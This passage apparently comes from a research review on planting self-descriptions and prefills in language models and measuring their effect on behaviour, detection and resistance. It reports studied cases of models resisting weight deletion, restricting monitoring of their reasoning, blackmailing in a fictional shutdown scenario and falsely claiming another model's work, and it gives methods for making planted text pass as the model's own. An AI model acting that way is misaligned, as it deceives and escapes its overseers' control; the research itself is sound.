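|---|---|---|
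| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 cells |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 cells |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |

Steering with trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them take more risks. This held overall even when the steering was up to eight times stronger, although behavior then changed in a few cells, sometimes toward caution. Steering with directions derived from the model's own choices had very large effects in the game those choices came from but only 7% as much effect in the other game, so these directions did not capture a general taste for risk.

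Task instructions seemed to be the exception because they reached both self-report and behavior. But an instruction to flip many cards is partly an instruction to choose a large number. The researchers built 12 directions for surface features like this, including one from the contrast between "Always choose a large number" and its opposite. They then removed the overlap from each steering direction v:

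v ← v − Σᵢ ⟨v, qᵢ⟩ qᵢ

The vectors qᵢ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover the 12 surface features. The formula subtracts the part of v that lies along them. After this subtraction, task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behavior (95% interval 18% to 47%), while directions from the model's own choices kept 74%.

The 32% figure is hard to interpret. In these games, choosing a large number is how a player takes a risk, so the procedure may have removed some of the instruction's real meaning. It may also have missed other wording cues, which would make 32% too high. Either way, a planted "I flip a lot of cards" could change a later choice because of the word "lot", without changing the model's attitude to risk.

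The result of 0 in 40 should not be carried straight over to prefills, because steering is not the same as text. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also used the descriptions and instructions as system prompts. At the standard steering strength, the prompts typically moved the models' answers about 11 times as far as steering did. To compare the balance of effects, the researchers calculated a behavioral share:

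behavioral share = b / (|b| + |s|)

Here b is the change in behavior and s is the change in self-report, both in log-odds. A share of 0.5 means both moved equally in the intended direction, and a share near 0 means almost all the movement was in self-report. The median share was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for trait descriptions. A share of 0.15 means behavior moved a little under a fifth as far as self-report.

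Trait text in a prompt changed behavior somewhat, and the amount varied by model. For the Big Five profile, the share was 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.44 in OLMo-3 7B. Most of these system prompts told the model to "act as if" it were a certain person, which encourages the behavior more strongly than a planted "I like taking risks" would. The study also used small models, one trait and single decisions, and larger models working on long tasks could behave differently.

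The researchers combined a direction that raised reported risk-taking with one that lowered actual risk-taking, or the reverse, and 77% of these combinations had the intended opposite effects on self-report and behavior. A model can therefore describe itself as cautious while it gambles more. Blandfort and Pawar found that self-descriptions are mostly generic. This result goes further, because the self-description changed and the behavior moved the other way.

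### Self-descriptions trained into the weights

Studies that train models on self-statements have found much clearer effects. Hao and Ho trained models to identify "I" with different things, using 1,200 question-and-answer pairs for each of five self-conceptions. They then asked each model to approve or reject a maintainer's proposal to end one part of its deployment, such as its weights or its goal. In another scenario, the model ranked which parts to carry over into a new deployment. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the models without this fine-tuning, averaged over five models.

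| What "I" refers to | Rejects the proposal to end it | Ranks it first to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | +45 | +74 |
| The running process | +52 | +45 (its accumulated context) |
| The model family | +27 | +55 (an archive of earlier versions) |
| The goal | +8 | +46 |
| The preferences | +24 | +4 |

When a proposal concerned something a model had not learned to identify with, the model's rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the models had not become more protective of everything. Models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 percentage points less likely to reject proposals about other things.

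The link between behavior and the trained claim is even clearer in scenarios about copies. A model that identifies with its weights should approve of their deletion more often if the same weights survive elsewhere. Hao and Ho presented models with a proposal to shut down the current deployment, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement. Models trained to identify with their weights approved 74% of the time when the replacement was identical and 18% when it was unrelated. Models without the training approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

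A general increase in self-protective talk can't explain that pattern. The training text was close to the later question, though, because it stated that the model ends when its weights no longer exist anywhere. A reader can infer from this that a being might object to deletion, even without a stated preference. The models also chose among labeled options in a described scenario, so the results show what they would approve rather than what they would do with access to real files.

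A prefill experiment could usefully test for the same pattern of results. If planting "I am these weights" makes the model object more to deleting the weights but not to ending the running process, the content of the claim matters. If it objects more to both equally, any unusual talk about the self might have had the same effect.

*Consciousness Cluster* (Chua et al., 2026) trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings, then tested it for 20 preferences that were absent from the examples. The trained model more often expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and asked for persistent memory and more independence. Other preferences, such as wanting a physical body, did not clearly change. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions but less strongly.

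Most of these tests measured what the models said they preferred, which Chua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The training also changed some of GPT-4.1's actions. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a proposal for analyzing models' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to restrict the monitoring. But it acted on its preferences only when someone invited it to, and it kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with them. Human writing often links consciousness to a right to privacy and survival, so the training may have taught the model which opinions go with the claim to be conscious, while changing its work only modestly.

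The most surprising behavioral result comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The training text consisted of short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one of six beliefs: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. Words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

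The researchers trained ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on a questionnaire written by clinicians. For each situation, the model chose among six replies, one for each belief. On kinds of questions that were not in the training data, such as how the model would cope or explain an event, it chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. Training on neutral reactions did not produce this increase.

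The effect extended to a task with no obvious connection to buses or self-esteem. On factual questions that they had answered correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions replied "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on "capable" reactions. Wu and colleagues predicted this before testing and found it in all five sets of models they tried. The result is hard to explain as wording copied from sentences about a late bus.

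It is less certain that the models had learned a belief about *themselves*. The training changed their judgments of other people by similar amounts, including someone who never appeared in the training text. A pessimistic view of everyone's abilities would also fit that result. But there is some evidence that the supposed speaker mattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies and 16.5 points when they appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam. The shift was only 13.8 points when the same sentences appeared as entries in the model's own thought diary, so first-person wording does not explain the difference.

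### Context compared with training

The results don't support a simple ranking in which training has the strongest effect, followed by prompting and then a single planted sentence. In the consciousness study, a system prompt telling GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning to act as if it were conscious generally shifted its preferences in the same directions as fine-tuning did, and the effects were much stronger. Text in the context can therefore change a model's stated preferences, at least when the text is an instruction.

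Wu and colleagues' study of first-person reactions suggests that prompting and training can produce similar answers for different reasons. They compared their trained models with models given the belief as a character description in the prompt. They estimated how much each method favored replies that expressed the belief, beyond a general shift toward positive or negative replies. When they controlled for how similar in meaning each reply was to the text the model had received, the effect of the prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.02 (interval −0.11 to 0.15). The effect of training remained, at 0.51 (interval 0.25 to 0.78).

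On this evidence, the prompted models mostly chose replies that resembled the description, while the trained models also favored replies that expressed the same belief in less similar terms. Controlling for similarity may be too strict for the prompts, because someone who understands the description "you feel incapable" will also choose replies close to it in meaning, so the control could remove some real understanding. The factual questions would test planted text more decisively.

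Training also seems harder to undo than a system prompt. Maiya and colleagues tested their models with eight instructions to break character, such as one to ignore role-play and respond in line with their "real identity". Models whose character came only from a system prompt often returned to the generic assistant, while those with the full character training kept their character best on average. A planted sentence would presumably be even easier to override than a system prompt, because it gives no instruction, but nobody seems to have measured this.

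A trait claim such as "I like taking risks" will therefore most likely change later self-descriptions noticeably and choices slightly and unevenly. A statement of intention about the task itself should have a larger effect, though part of that effect may come from the wording. These predictions are based on results from other kinds of text. The studies of risk-taking, consciousness and first-person reactions compared internal changes or training with prompts, and none included the same sentence in the assistant's turn.

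An experimenter could fill this gap by placing the same description in the assistant's turn and in the system prompt, then measuring a later self-report and choice in separate copies of the conversation. The behavioral share would show whether a planted claim acts more like a trait description or an instruction. If "I like taking risks" moves self-report by 2.0 in log-odds and the choice by 0.3, the share is 0.3/2.3, or 0.13, which is close to the median for trait prompts. If it moves both by 0.3, the share is 0.5, which is close to the median for task instructions, even though the effect on the choice is the same. The experimenter should therefore report both changes alongside the share.

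## Checking whether the model notices or rejects the planted text

Suppose the model catches the duplicate expense in half of its runs, whether the planted sentence is "I am careful with figures" or "I am careless with figures". Self-descriptions may have no effect on this task. But the model may also have treated the sentence as someone else's words and ignored it, or accepted it as its own and checked the list anyway because training has made checking a strong habit. In either of the last two cases, we could infer little from the null result about the self-descriptions that the model produces unprompted.

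Rejection can also make a real effect look smaller. Assistants rarely call themselves careless, so a model is more likely to reject "careless" than "careful". If it does reject "careless", the experiment compares "careful" with something close to an empty turn.

The experimenter therefore needs to measure both detection (whether the model, when asked, correctly judges that the text was not its own) and resistance (whether it returns to its baseline behavior). Nobody appears to have measured either for a planted self-description, so the best evidence comes from planted preferences.

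### Detection and resistance in Claude Opus 4.5

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on their stable everyday preferences. In the main condition, the planted text argued for the option the model normally rejected. GPT-5 judged each continuation and counted it as resistance if the continuation's final position differed from the planted one. The researchers then asked the tested model whether any of its earlier content had come from tampering. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

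They scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("me" | the model wrote the text) + P("not me" | someone else wrote or altered it)]

The score is the average of a model's accuracy on planted text and its accuracy on its own text, so a model that always answers "not me" scores 50%, the same as guessing. With planted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. It never answered "not me" about its own text, so this score means it identified only about 35% of the planted text (½ × (1 + 0.352) = 0.676). It resisted the planted reasoning in 48.6% of runs.

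Each run falls into one of four combinations. Wang and colleagues report the 25% and 11% figures in this table, and the other two follow from the overall rates.

| Planted reasoning, Opus 4.5 | Resisted | Followed the planted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the text as foreign | 24% | 11% |
| Claimed the text as its own | 25% | 40% |

In a quarter of runs, Opus returned to its usual choice but still claimed all the text as its own. The results depended on where the planted text was placed. When it opened the answer, Opus flagged it but followed it in 28% of runs, and resisted it without flagging it in 12%. When it was a completed earlier turn, the figures were 4% and 28%. A completed turn is the most practical placement for a self-description, and the main danger there is that the model returns to its usual behavior without flagging the text.

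Across models, placements and both directions of argument, balanced accuracy and the resistance rate had a correlation of only 0.08, so how well a model detects planted text barely predicts how often it resists. But this correlation compares whole conditions. Among the individual runs in the table, Opus resisted in about two-thirds of those it flagged and 38% of the others.

Even that link may run the other way, with resistance to the planted text leading to its detection. Opus was asked about authorship after it had replied, so it could use the contradiction between its answer and the planted text as evidence. When Opus explained why it had flagged a completed earlier turn, it cited such a contradiction in half of the cases.

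### Style affects detection and direction affects resistance

Wang and colleagues varied two features of the planted text to separate the causes. The text either supported or opposed the model's usual choice, and it was either in the tested model's own wording or reworded by another model with the same argument. The table gives odds ratios, where 2 means that the change doubles the odds, p/(1 − p), of detection or resistance.

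| Model | Detection: foreign wording | Detection: opposing preference | Resistance: foreign wording | Resistance: opposing preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

Foreign wording raised detection in the Claude models far more than an opposing preference did. In Gemini 3 Flash, the opposing preference had the much larger effect. The other four models almost never flagged planted text, though some could when its style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of planted text written in all capitals but 96% of text written in cutesy internet baby talk.

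All eight models resisted planted text far more often when it stated a preference opposed to their usual one than when it agreed. This is partly due to how resistance was measured. Every question had passed the stability filter, so a model that ignored the planted text completely would still count as resisting nearly all the opposing text and almost none of the agreeing text. The large ratios show that the models strongly tended to give their usual answers, but not that they noticed a conflict. When the researchers added questions that Opus answered less consistently, it resisted the planted text much less often on them but detected it about as often.

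Another 331 questions came closer to self-description. Some asked whether the model would say things like "Increasing my power is the highest priority for me", and the rest asked for moral judgments. When the planted reasoning opposed its usual answer, Opus resisted it 86.8% of the time, but its balanced detection accuracy fell to 52.7%, barely better than guessing. When it objected, it blamed the question or described its earlier answer as overthinking. It essentially never identified the text as inserted.

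A planted "I have no restrictions" could fail in the same way. The model might return to its usual behavior in almost every run and still identify the sentence as its own, so a low detection rate would not show that the planted text had worked.

Some self-descriptions are also easier to detect because of what they claim. When the planted text came at the start of the answer, 57% of Opus's explanations for flagging it cited experiences or preferences that Opus said it did not have. In one case, Opus objected to a planted statement about liking chewy gummies, saying that it cannot taste. A model would probably object in this way more often to "I love taking risks" than to "I check figures twice."

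### Cues that have nothing to do with authorship

A model can correctly judge who wrote a message by using a clue that would not be present in another experiment. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, added a tag full of encoded characters to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved transcripts. Inspect's transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the tested model received it, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as evidence of tampering. On ordinary chats, leaving the tags in raised Opus's attribution rate from 10% to 34%. On coding transcripts, the rate fell by 8.5 points, but that could be chance because each condition had only 47 transcripts.

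The planted reasoning was more visibly odd, and 97% of Opus's explanations for flagging it mentioned unusual structure, mainly the typed "thinking" tag in front of it. The tag can't be the whole cause, because the untampered reply in the paper's comparison has one too, and Opus raised no false alarms on untampered replies in the main test. A model's stated reason for disowning text is also a self-report, so it may be wrong.

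Some models also take credit for another model's successful work. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and passed the tests. Gemini said it had done the work and remembered "the whole thinking process". In the expenses task, a model that has just found the duplicate might claim the whole conversation as its own, including the planted sentence. Its answer about authorship would then depend partly on whether it had succeeded at the task.

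Other models deny authorship too often. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had apparently taken seriously harmful actions. That figure can't be compared with a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the model denies writing harmful transcripts it did write, because it is difficult to get a model to produce such transcripts by itself.

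### What models notice when nobody asks

Models rarely remark on planted text unless someone asks about it. In a separate test of 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 ordinary conversations with text from other sources. When they asked how likely a particular turn was to have been inserted, Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4o scored 0.43, so it tended to rate the replaced turns as less likely to have been inserted than the originals. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering.

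In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the replacement turn discussed a software tool called LangChain. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100%. When told to continue, it ignored the strange turn and carried on with the original subject. So a model that doesn't complain about a planted sentence hasn't necessarily accepted it. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by four of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also described detection as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

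Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, used a much cruder form of interference. While 19 open-weight models answered factual questions, a program replaced every "the" in their output with another word, such as "canoe". Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been substituted. Models more often invented an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user, and one apologized for having written "Rowboat".

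Cetoli also found that later tokens became harder for every model to predict. Almost any nonsense word would have that effect, so it doesn't show that the models detected interference in particular.

The wording of the question also affects how well a model detects planted text. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy at detecting planted reasoning was 72% with the standard question, 86% when the question explained how prefills work and what signs to look for, and 96% when the model could reason first. For completed earlier turns, either change raised it from near chance to about 70%. A question that didn't mention insertion gave lower scores throughout. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that ten open-weight models do not reliably recognize prefilled responses and that their answers depend on how the question is framed. Even reasoning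 models usually did only modestly better than chance at detecting edits to their own reasoning in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), and the difference was often not significant.

A warning at the start of the conversation has a stronger effect, because it changes the behavior itself. Wang and colleagues added a system prompt telling the model that some assistant text might be inserted and that it should not let such text steer it. Opus's resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, and its detection rose by 24 to 28 points. But Opus also began to overcorrect, and its rate of apparent resistance rose from 1% to 12% when the earlier turns had not been tampered with. An experimenter who warns the model is therefore no longer measuring how it responds to words that appear to be its own.

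### How a model judges whether it meant to say something

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, investigated what Claude models rely on internally when they judge whether they meant to say something. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, filled in a random word as the model's reply, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

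Lindsey then took the activation pattern associated with the planted word and added it while Claude Opus 4.1 processed the original sentence, before the planted word appeared. The model now disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

Two controls support this result. One added patterns for unrelated words, to check whether any disturbance would make the model more accepting. The other added the correct pattern only at the follow-up question, which did not have a similar effect. The judgment therefore seems to rely partly on activations from before the planted word, which reflect what the model was about to say. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models.

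Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked the model to think of a food and planted "Haggis is" at the start of its answer, it correctly reported a prefill. They then replaced the information stored at the user's request with information from a different request, "Describe haggis". In five topics tested this way, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 56% and 99% before the swap. After it, the probability fell to 16% in one topic and below 1% in the other four. The opposite swap made the model report prefills that didn't exist.

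This comparison can reveal a counterfactual self-description whenever it differs from what the model was about to say about itself. Making the request open-ended may not help much, because chat models had usually chosen a topic before they produced the first word.

Foreign text can also affect a model that never flags it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy, the spread of the probabilities for the next token:

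H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the entropy H is low when the model is confident. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same prompts. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no difference. The models used a separate internal mechanism to answer whether they had written a text, so a model can answer "me" while still processing the text differently from its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that behavior after a prefill differs from natural behavior. With open weights, an experimenter can compare entropy after the planted self-description with entropy after one the model wrote, without asking the model a question that might affect the task.

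### Evidence on newer models

Most of these results come from older models, and many newer models don't accept partial prefills. For that reason, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had to drop eight test scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, even though it improves on most alignment measures, so resistance doesn't necessarily rise with every release. This result covers whether the model follows a prefill, not whether it detects one. No comparable detection figures seem to exist for Claude Fable 5.2 or other recent models, but experimenters can still plant completed turns in these models' conversations and measure the rates directly.

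### A checking procedure

The following steps adapt these findings to the expenses experiment.

1. **Match the model's style.** Have the tested model write the planted turn itself, with five of its ordinary replies as examples. In the preference experiments, this reduced Opus 4.5's detection from 34% to 6% for planted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of an answer, and from 9% to 0% for a completed turn. Resistance fell too, but by less. Asking a *different* model to imitate the style is riskier, because several models found such imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary foreign text.
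2. **Remove artifacts.** Inspect the raw request that the program sends, since a transcript viewer may hide tags. Check spacing and punctuation as well. Opus occasionally flagged text because of a missing space.
3. **Plant statements that agree with the baseline as well as ones that oppose it.** If the model flags "careful" and "careless" equally often, the wording or format is probably at fault. If it flags only "careless", the claim itself is the likelier cause.
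4. **Record the outcome before asking about authorship.** Within one conversation, an earlier question would act as a warning. Ask the same question after self-descriptions that the model really did write, to get a false-alarm rate.
5. **Ask for a fresh self-description in a separate copy of the conversation**, cut off before the expenses. This shows whether the model still stands by the planted claim.
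6. **Report the result for all runs first**, with the detection and false-alarm rates for each statement, and then the result without the detected runs.

The fifth step is needed because resistance is harder to see here than with preferences. A model that picks tea after a planted argument for coffee has plainly reverted. A model that catches the duplicate after "I am careless" may have reverted, or it may have caught the duplicate by chance, as it does in half of its baseline runs. The two questions together help to interpret a null result:

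| Authorship answer | Fresh self-description | Likeliest reading of a null result |
|---|---|---|
| "Me" | Repeats the planted claim | The claim has little effect on this task |
| "Me" | Returns to the baseline description | The model silently rejected the claim |
| "Not me" | Either | The model treated the text as foreign, so the test is weak |

Only the top row gives much evidence that self-descriptions don't affect behavior, and even there a strong checking habit could hide a small effect. Using a task for which the model has a less practiced routine would help rule that out.

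### Why dropping detected runs can create a false effect

Discarding every run in which the model answers "not me" can undo the random assignment, as discarding refusals can. The model gives its answer after the task, so its performance on the task can influence that answer.

In an invented example, the planted sentence describes the model as either "careful" or "careless" and has no effect on its work. The model catches the duplicate in 100 of 200 runs with each version. With "careful", it later disowns the sentence in 10% of runs, whether or not it caught the duplicate. With "careless", it disowns the sentence in 10% of the runs where it missed the duplicate and 40% of the runs where it caught it, because catching the duplicate contradicts the claim.

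| | Caught, kept | Missed, kept | Catch rate after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Careful" | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| "Careless" | 60 | 90 | 40% |

Dropping the detected runs has produced a 10-point effect where there was none, in the direction the experimenter hoped to find. Credit for success could bias the result in the opposite direction if a model that catches the duplicate becomes more willing to claim everything in the transcript.

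Opus 4.5 often flagged planted text and followed it anyway. So the experimenter also can't correct for detection by assuming the text had no effect in the runs where the model flagged it and scaling up the overall result.

A safer method is to screen wordings instead of runs. For each matched pair of reworded statements, the experimenter asks the model whether it wrote each statement, using separate copies of the conversation that stop before the expenses so that the answers can't depend on how the task went. If the model often flags either statement as not its own, the experimenter drops both, so the two conditions keep the same set of wordings. The remaining comparison is fair, but it applies only to claims the model doesn't often flag, and those may be the ones closest to its usual self-descriptions.

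## Whether planted statements act like statements the model makes itself

A planted sentence can look like the model's own and still differ from one the model would have generated. Choosing the statement by coin flip ensures that nothing else causes both the statement and the behavior, but the statement then carries no information about the model or the conversation, as an unprompted "I am careful" would.

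An invented model shows how large this gap can be. In formal conversations, it always calls itself careful, and it catches the duplicate expense 90% of the time with or without the statement. In casual conversations, it never calls itself careful. There it catches the duplicate 40% of the time, or 48% if an experimenter plants the statement. A user who sees the unprompted statement can rightly expect a catch rate of 90% instead of 40%. This difference has two parts:

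difference in catch rate = effect of the statement where the model makes it + difference between the conversations themselves

Suppose a model makes a statement about itself only in formal conversations, where the statement is accurate and doesn't change its behavior. Planting the same statement in a casual conversation shifts its behavior by 8 points. An experimenter who plants it in equal numbers of formal and casual conversations will find an average effect of 4 points. That effect is real, but it comes entirely from conversations where the model would never have made the statement, so it doesn't measure the effect of the model's own statements.

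*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence that predicted a model's decision but barely affected it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read résumés and decided whether to offer an interview. When its reasoning included "Therefore, the answer is no", it decided against an interview 99% of the time, but the earlier reasoning had already determined that decision.

A planted statement affects the model differently from one the model wrote itself only if the experimenter changes the wording, changes the conversation around it, or leaves out reasoning that led to it. If the experimenter inserts a sampled reply, token for token, into a fresh copy of the same conversation, the model computes essentially the same probabilities for what comes next as it did after writing the reply.

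### Planting answers the model rarely gives

Huang and Zhang made the most direct comparison so far between planted statements and a model's own, using moral verdicts rather than self-descriptions. Each model judged each of 240 short accounts 21 times. All 21 verdicts agreed on most accounts, but each of nine models had between 26 and 50 accounts on which it gave the less common verdict itself at least once.

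The researchers planted several kinds of text as the model's earlier reply, including a bare verdict and a rationale that the same model had written on request, at its usual length or twice as long. They planted these on both sides of all 240 accounts, along with the model's natural minority answers where they existed. They then asked for a final answer, with no pressure from the user.

Their measure was churn, which is how often the final answer differs from the planted one. Some churn would occur even if the model ignored the planted text completely. Suppose it answered "wrong" 17 times out of 21 and "acceptable" four times. After a planted "acceptable", a model that ignored the text would answer "wrong" 81% of the time. Huang and Zhang therefore divide the observed churn by this expected churn:

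retained churn = observed churn / churn expected if the model ignored the planted text

If the model in the example answers "wrong" only 34% of the time, the retained churn is 0.34/0.81, or 0.42. A value of 1 means the planted text has no effect on the model, and 0 means the model never departs from it. The table covers 321 pairs of accounts and models, with an expected churn of 79%.

| Planted text | Observed churn | Retained churn |
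|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 42% | 0.53 |
| Rationale, usual length | 31% | 0.40 |
| Rationale, double length | 29% | 0.37 |
| The model's natural answer | 33% | 0.42 |

On average, the regenerated rationale and the natural answer influenced the models almost equally, while the bare verdict influenced them less. This is encouraging for planted text that the tested model writes itself. But the gap between natural and regenerated text ranged from about −39 to +36 points across models, and the intervals for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini did not overlap. Regenerated text can therefore be a bad substitute for the particular model under test even if it is a good one on average.

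The comparison also depended on the user's next message. With no pressure, the models abandoned the bare verdict about 9 points more often than their natural answer. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, they abandoned both equally often. In nine of ten models, almost any user message made the model switch from its rare verdict back to its usual one, which Huang and Zhang attribute mostly to the model's tendency to give its usual answers rather than to deference. A model would probably abandon a rare self-description just as easily, which is another reason to put the task directly after it.

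One of Huang and Zhang's controls resembled a planted self-description: a passage as long as the rationale that contained a claim of careful deliberation but no argument. In four Claude models, it protected the verdict against an opposing opinion almost as well as the real rationale (within about 2 points). Removing the claim of diligence but keeping the filler reduced this protection by 10 points when the user said "I don't think your answer is right", but had no clear effect when the user stated an opposing opinion. On arithmetic problems, filler that included a claim that the work had been checked did no better than filler without it. So a claim of care can make a model keep its answer, but much of the apparent effect comes from the length and form of the text.

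### Sentences resampled inside the reasoning

Handwritten text performed much worse when it had to fit into a chain of reasoning. Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and will erase Alex that afternoon. They collected reasoning that had led to blackmail, inserted a sentence meant to discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or a question about ethics, and let the model continue. They ran a similar test with whistleblowing.

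The inserted sentences were handwritten, copied from another model's reasoning, copied from a different run of the same model, or resampled. To resample a sentence, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. Sentences from the first three sources barely affected the final outcome. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing.

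The immediate reactions in the blackmail scenario were more alike:

| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones, but the resampled sentences changed their plans only slightly more often. An experimenter who looked only at the next few words would have missed most of the difference in outcomes. Sentences from a different run of the same model did no better than handwritten ones, so a planted sentence has to fit the point where it appears as well as match the model's style.

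However, resampled sentences may have worked better partly because their content gave the model a more specific reason to stop. The researchers selected them by how similar their meaning was to the target, and a sentence that met this criterion could also mention a detail of the case. A handwritten line like "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit any case.

The same study tested statements that resemble self-descriptions of intention, such as "My primary goal is survival." Macar and colleagues generated 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail for each of four models, then resampled from each sentence 100 times. If a removed idea came back later in the reasoning, they resampled again until it stayed away. They compared the outcomes with and without the idea using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

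D = Σ p′ ln(p′/p)

Here p is the probability of an outcome with the idea present, p′ is the probability without it, and the sum covers six outcomes from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. A value of 0 means removing the idea does not change these probabilities. Self-preservation statements had values of about 0.001 to 0.003. For an evenly balanced choice between two outcomes, that would be a shift of only 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. The models also stopped producing self-preservation statements after fewer rounds of resampling than any other kind of sentence, taking one to four rounds.

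Adding self-preservation statements also had almost no effect, whether they were handwritten or resampled, so unnatural wording can't explain the null result. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements work more like rationalizations than causes. They don't conclude that self-preservation plays no role in the models, because they studied only the text and used a narrow set of prompts. The statements may also have added little to the scenario, since the emails already announce the shutdown and the prompt tells the assistant to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals.

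### Essays the model seemed to choose

How much a text later influences the model that wrote it might depend on whether the model was ordered to write it or apparently chose to. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a design from research on cognitive dissonance. In that research, people who argue for a view they don't hold often move toward it afterward, especially if they believe they were free to refuse.

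In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 positive essays about Vladimir Putin, 50 negative ones and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. The researchers then introduced the next task as unrelated and asked the model to give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four seven-point questions. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Compared with the control essay, the positive essay raised the ratings by d = 2.16 and the negative essay lowered them by d = 1.80.

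In the second study, which used 900 conversations, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay in some conversations. In others, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The difference between the positive and negative essays was d = 3.23 under orders and d = 4.18 with apparent choice. On the study's standardized scale, the gap was 1.76 under orders and 2.32 with apparent choice, so about three-quarters of it was present without any choice. Apparent choice had a clear extra effect for positive essays (d = 0.98) and a weak one for negative essays (d = 0.25). The researchers attribute this imbalance to a small general rise in ratings under the choice prompt.

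These effects are much larger than those usually found in research on people, probably in part because repeated conversations with one model vary less than people do. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift could be what they call a context window effect, in which positive text makes further positive text more likely. They argue that this can't explain the influence of choice, and they take that influence as evidence of "a functional analog" of a human sense of self, though they do not claim that GPT-4o is conscious.

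Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject that reading. They repeated the first study three times, with the essay either written by the model or supplied by the user. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in every version, including one that presented the exchange as a single block of text with labels showing who wrote what. They argue that the model is responding to its context in general, and that the result can be explained without referring to a self.

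The experiments by Cummins et al. show that an essay can sway a model that didn't write it. But they did not repeat the choice manipulation, which was the main evidence for the stronger claim. The effect can also be larger in one case than the other, even if it appears both when the model writes the essay and when it doesn't. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had described mimicry rather than sentience, and that new data invalidate the evidence against them.

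Other work suggests that telling a model it wrote a text does make some difference. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when told they had written the argument in an earlier session than when shown the same argument anonymously. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.5 to 18.7 points.

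Even if having a free choice affects GPT-4o, that may be because the model has learned how such experiments turn out. The offer of free choice comes from a classic design that textbooks describe at length. In Bose's study, gpt-oss-120B went along with a mistaken majority only when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment. Lehr and colleagues did not name their experiment in the prompt, but their instructions closely follow the human versions.

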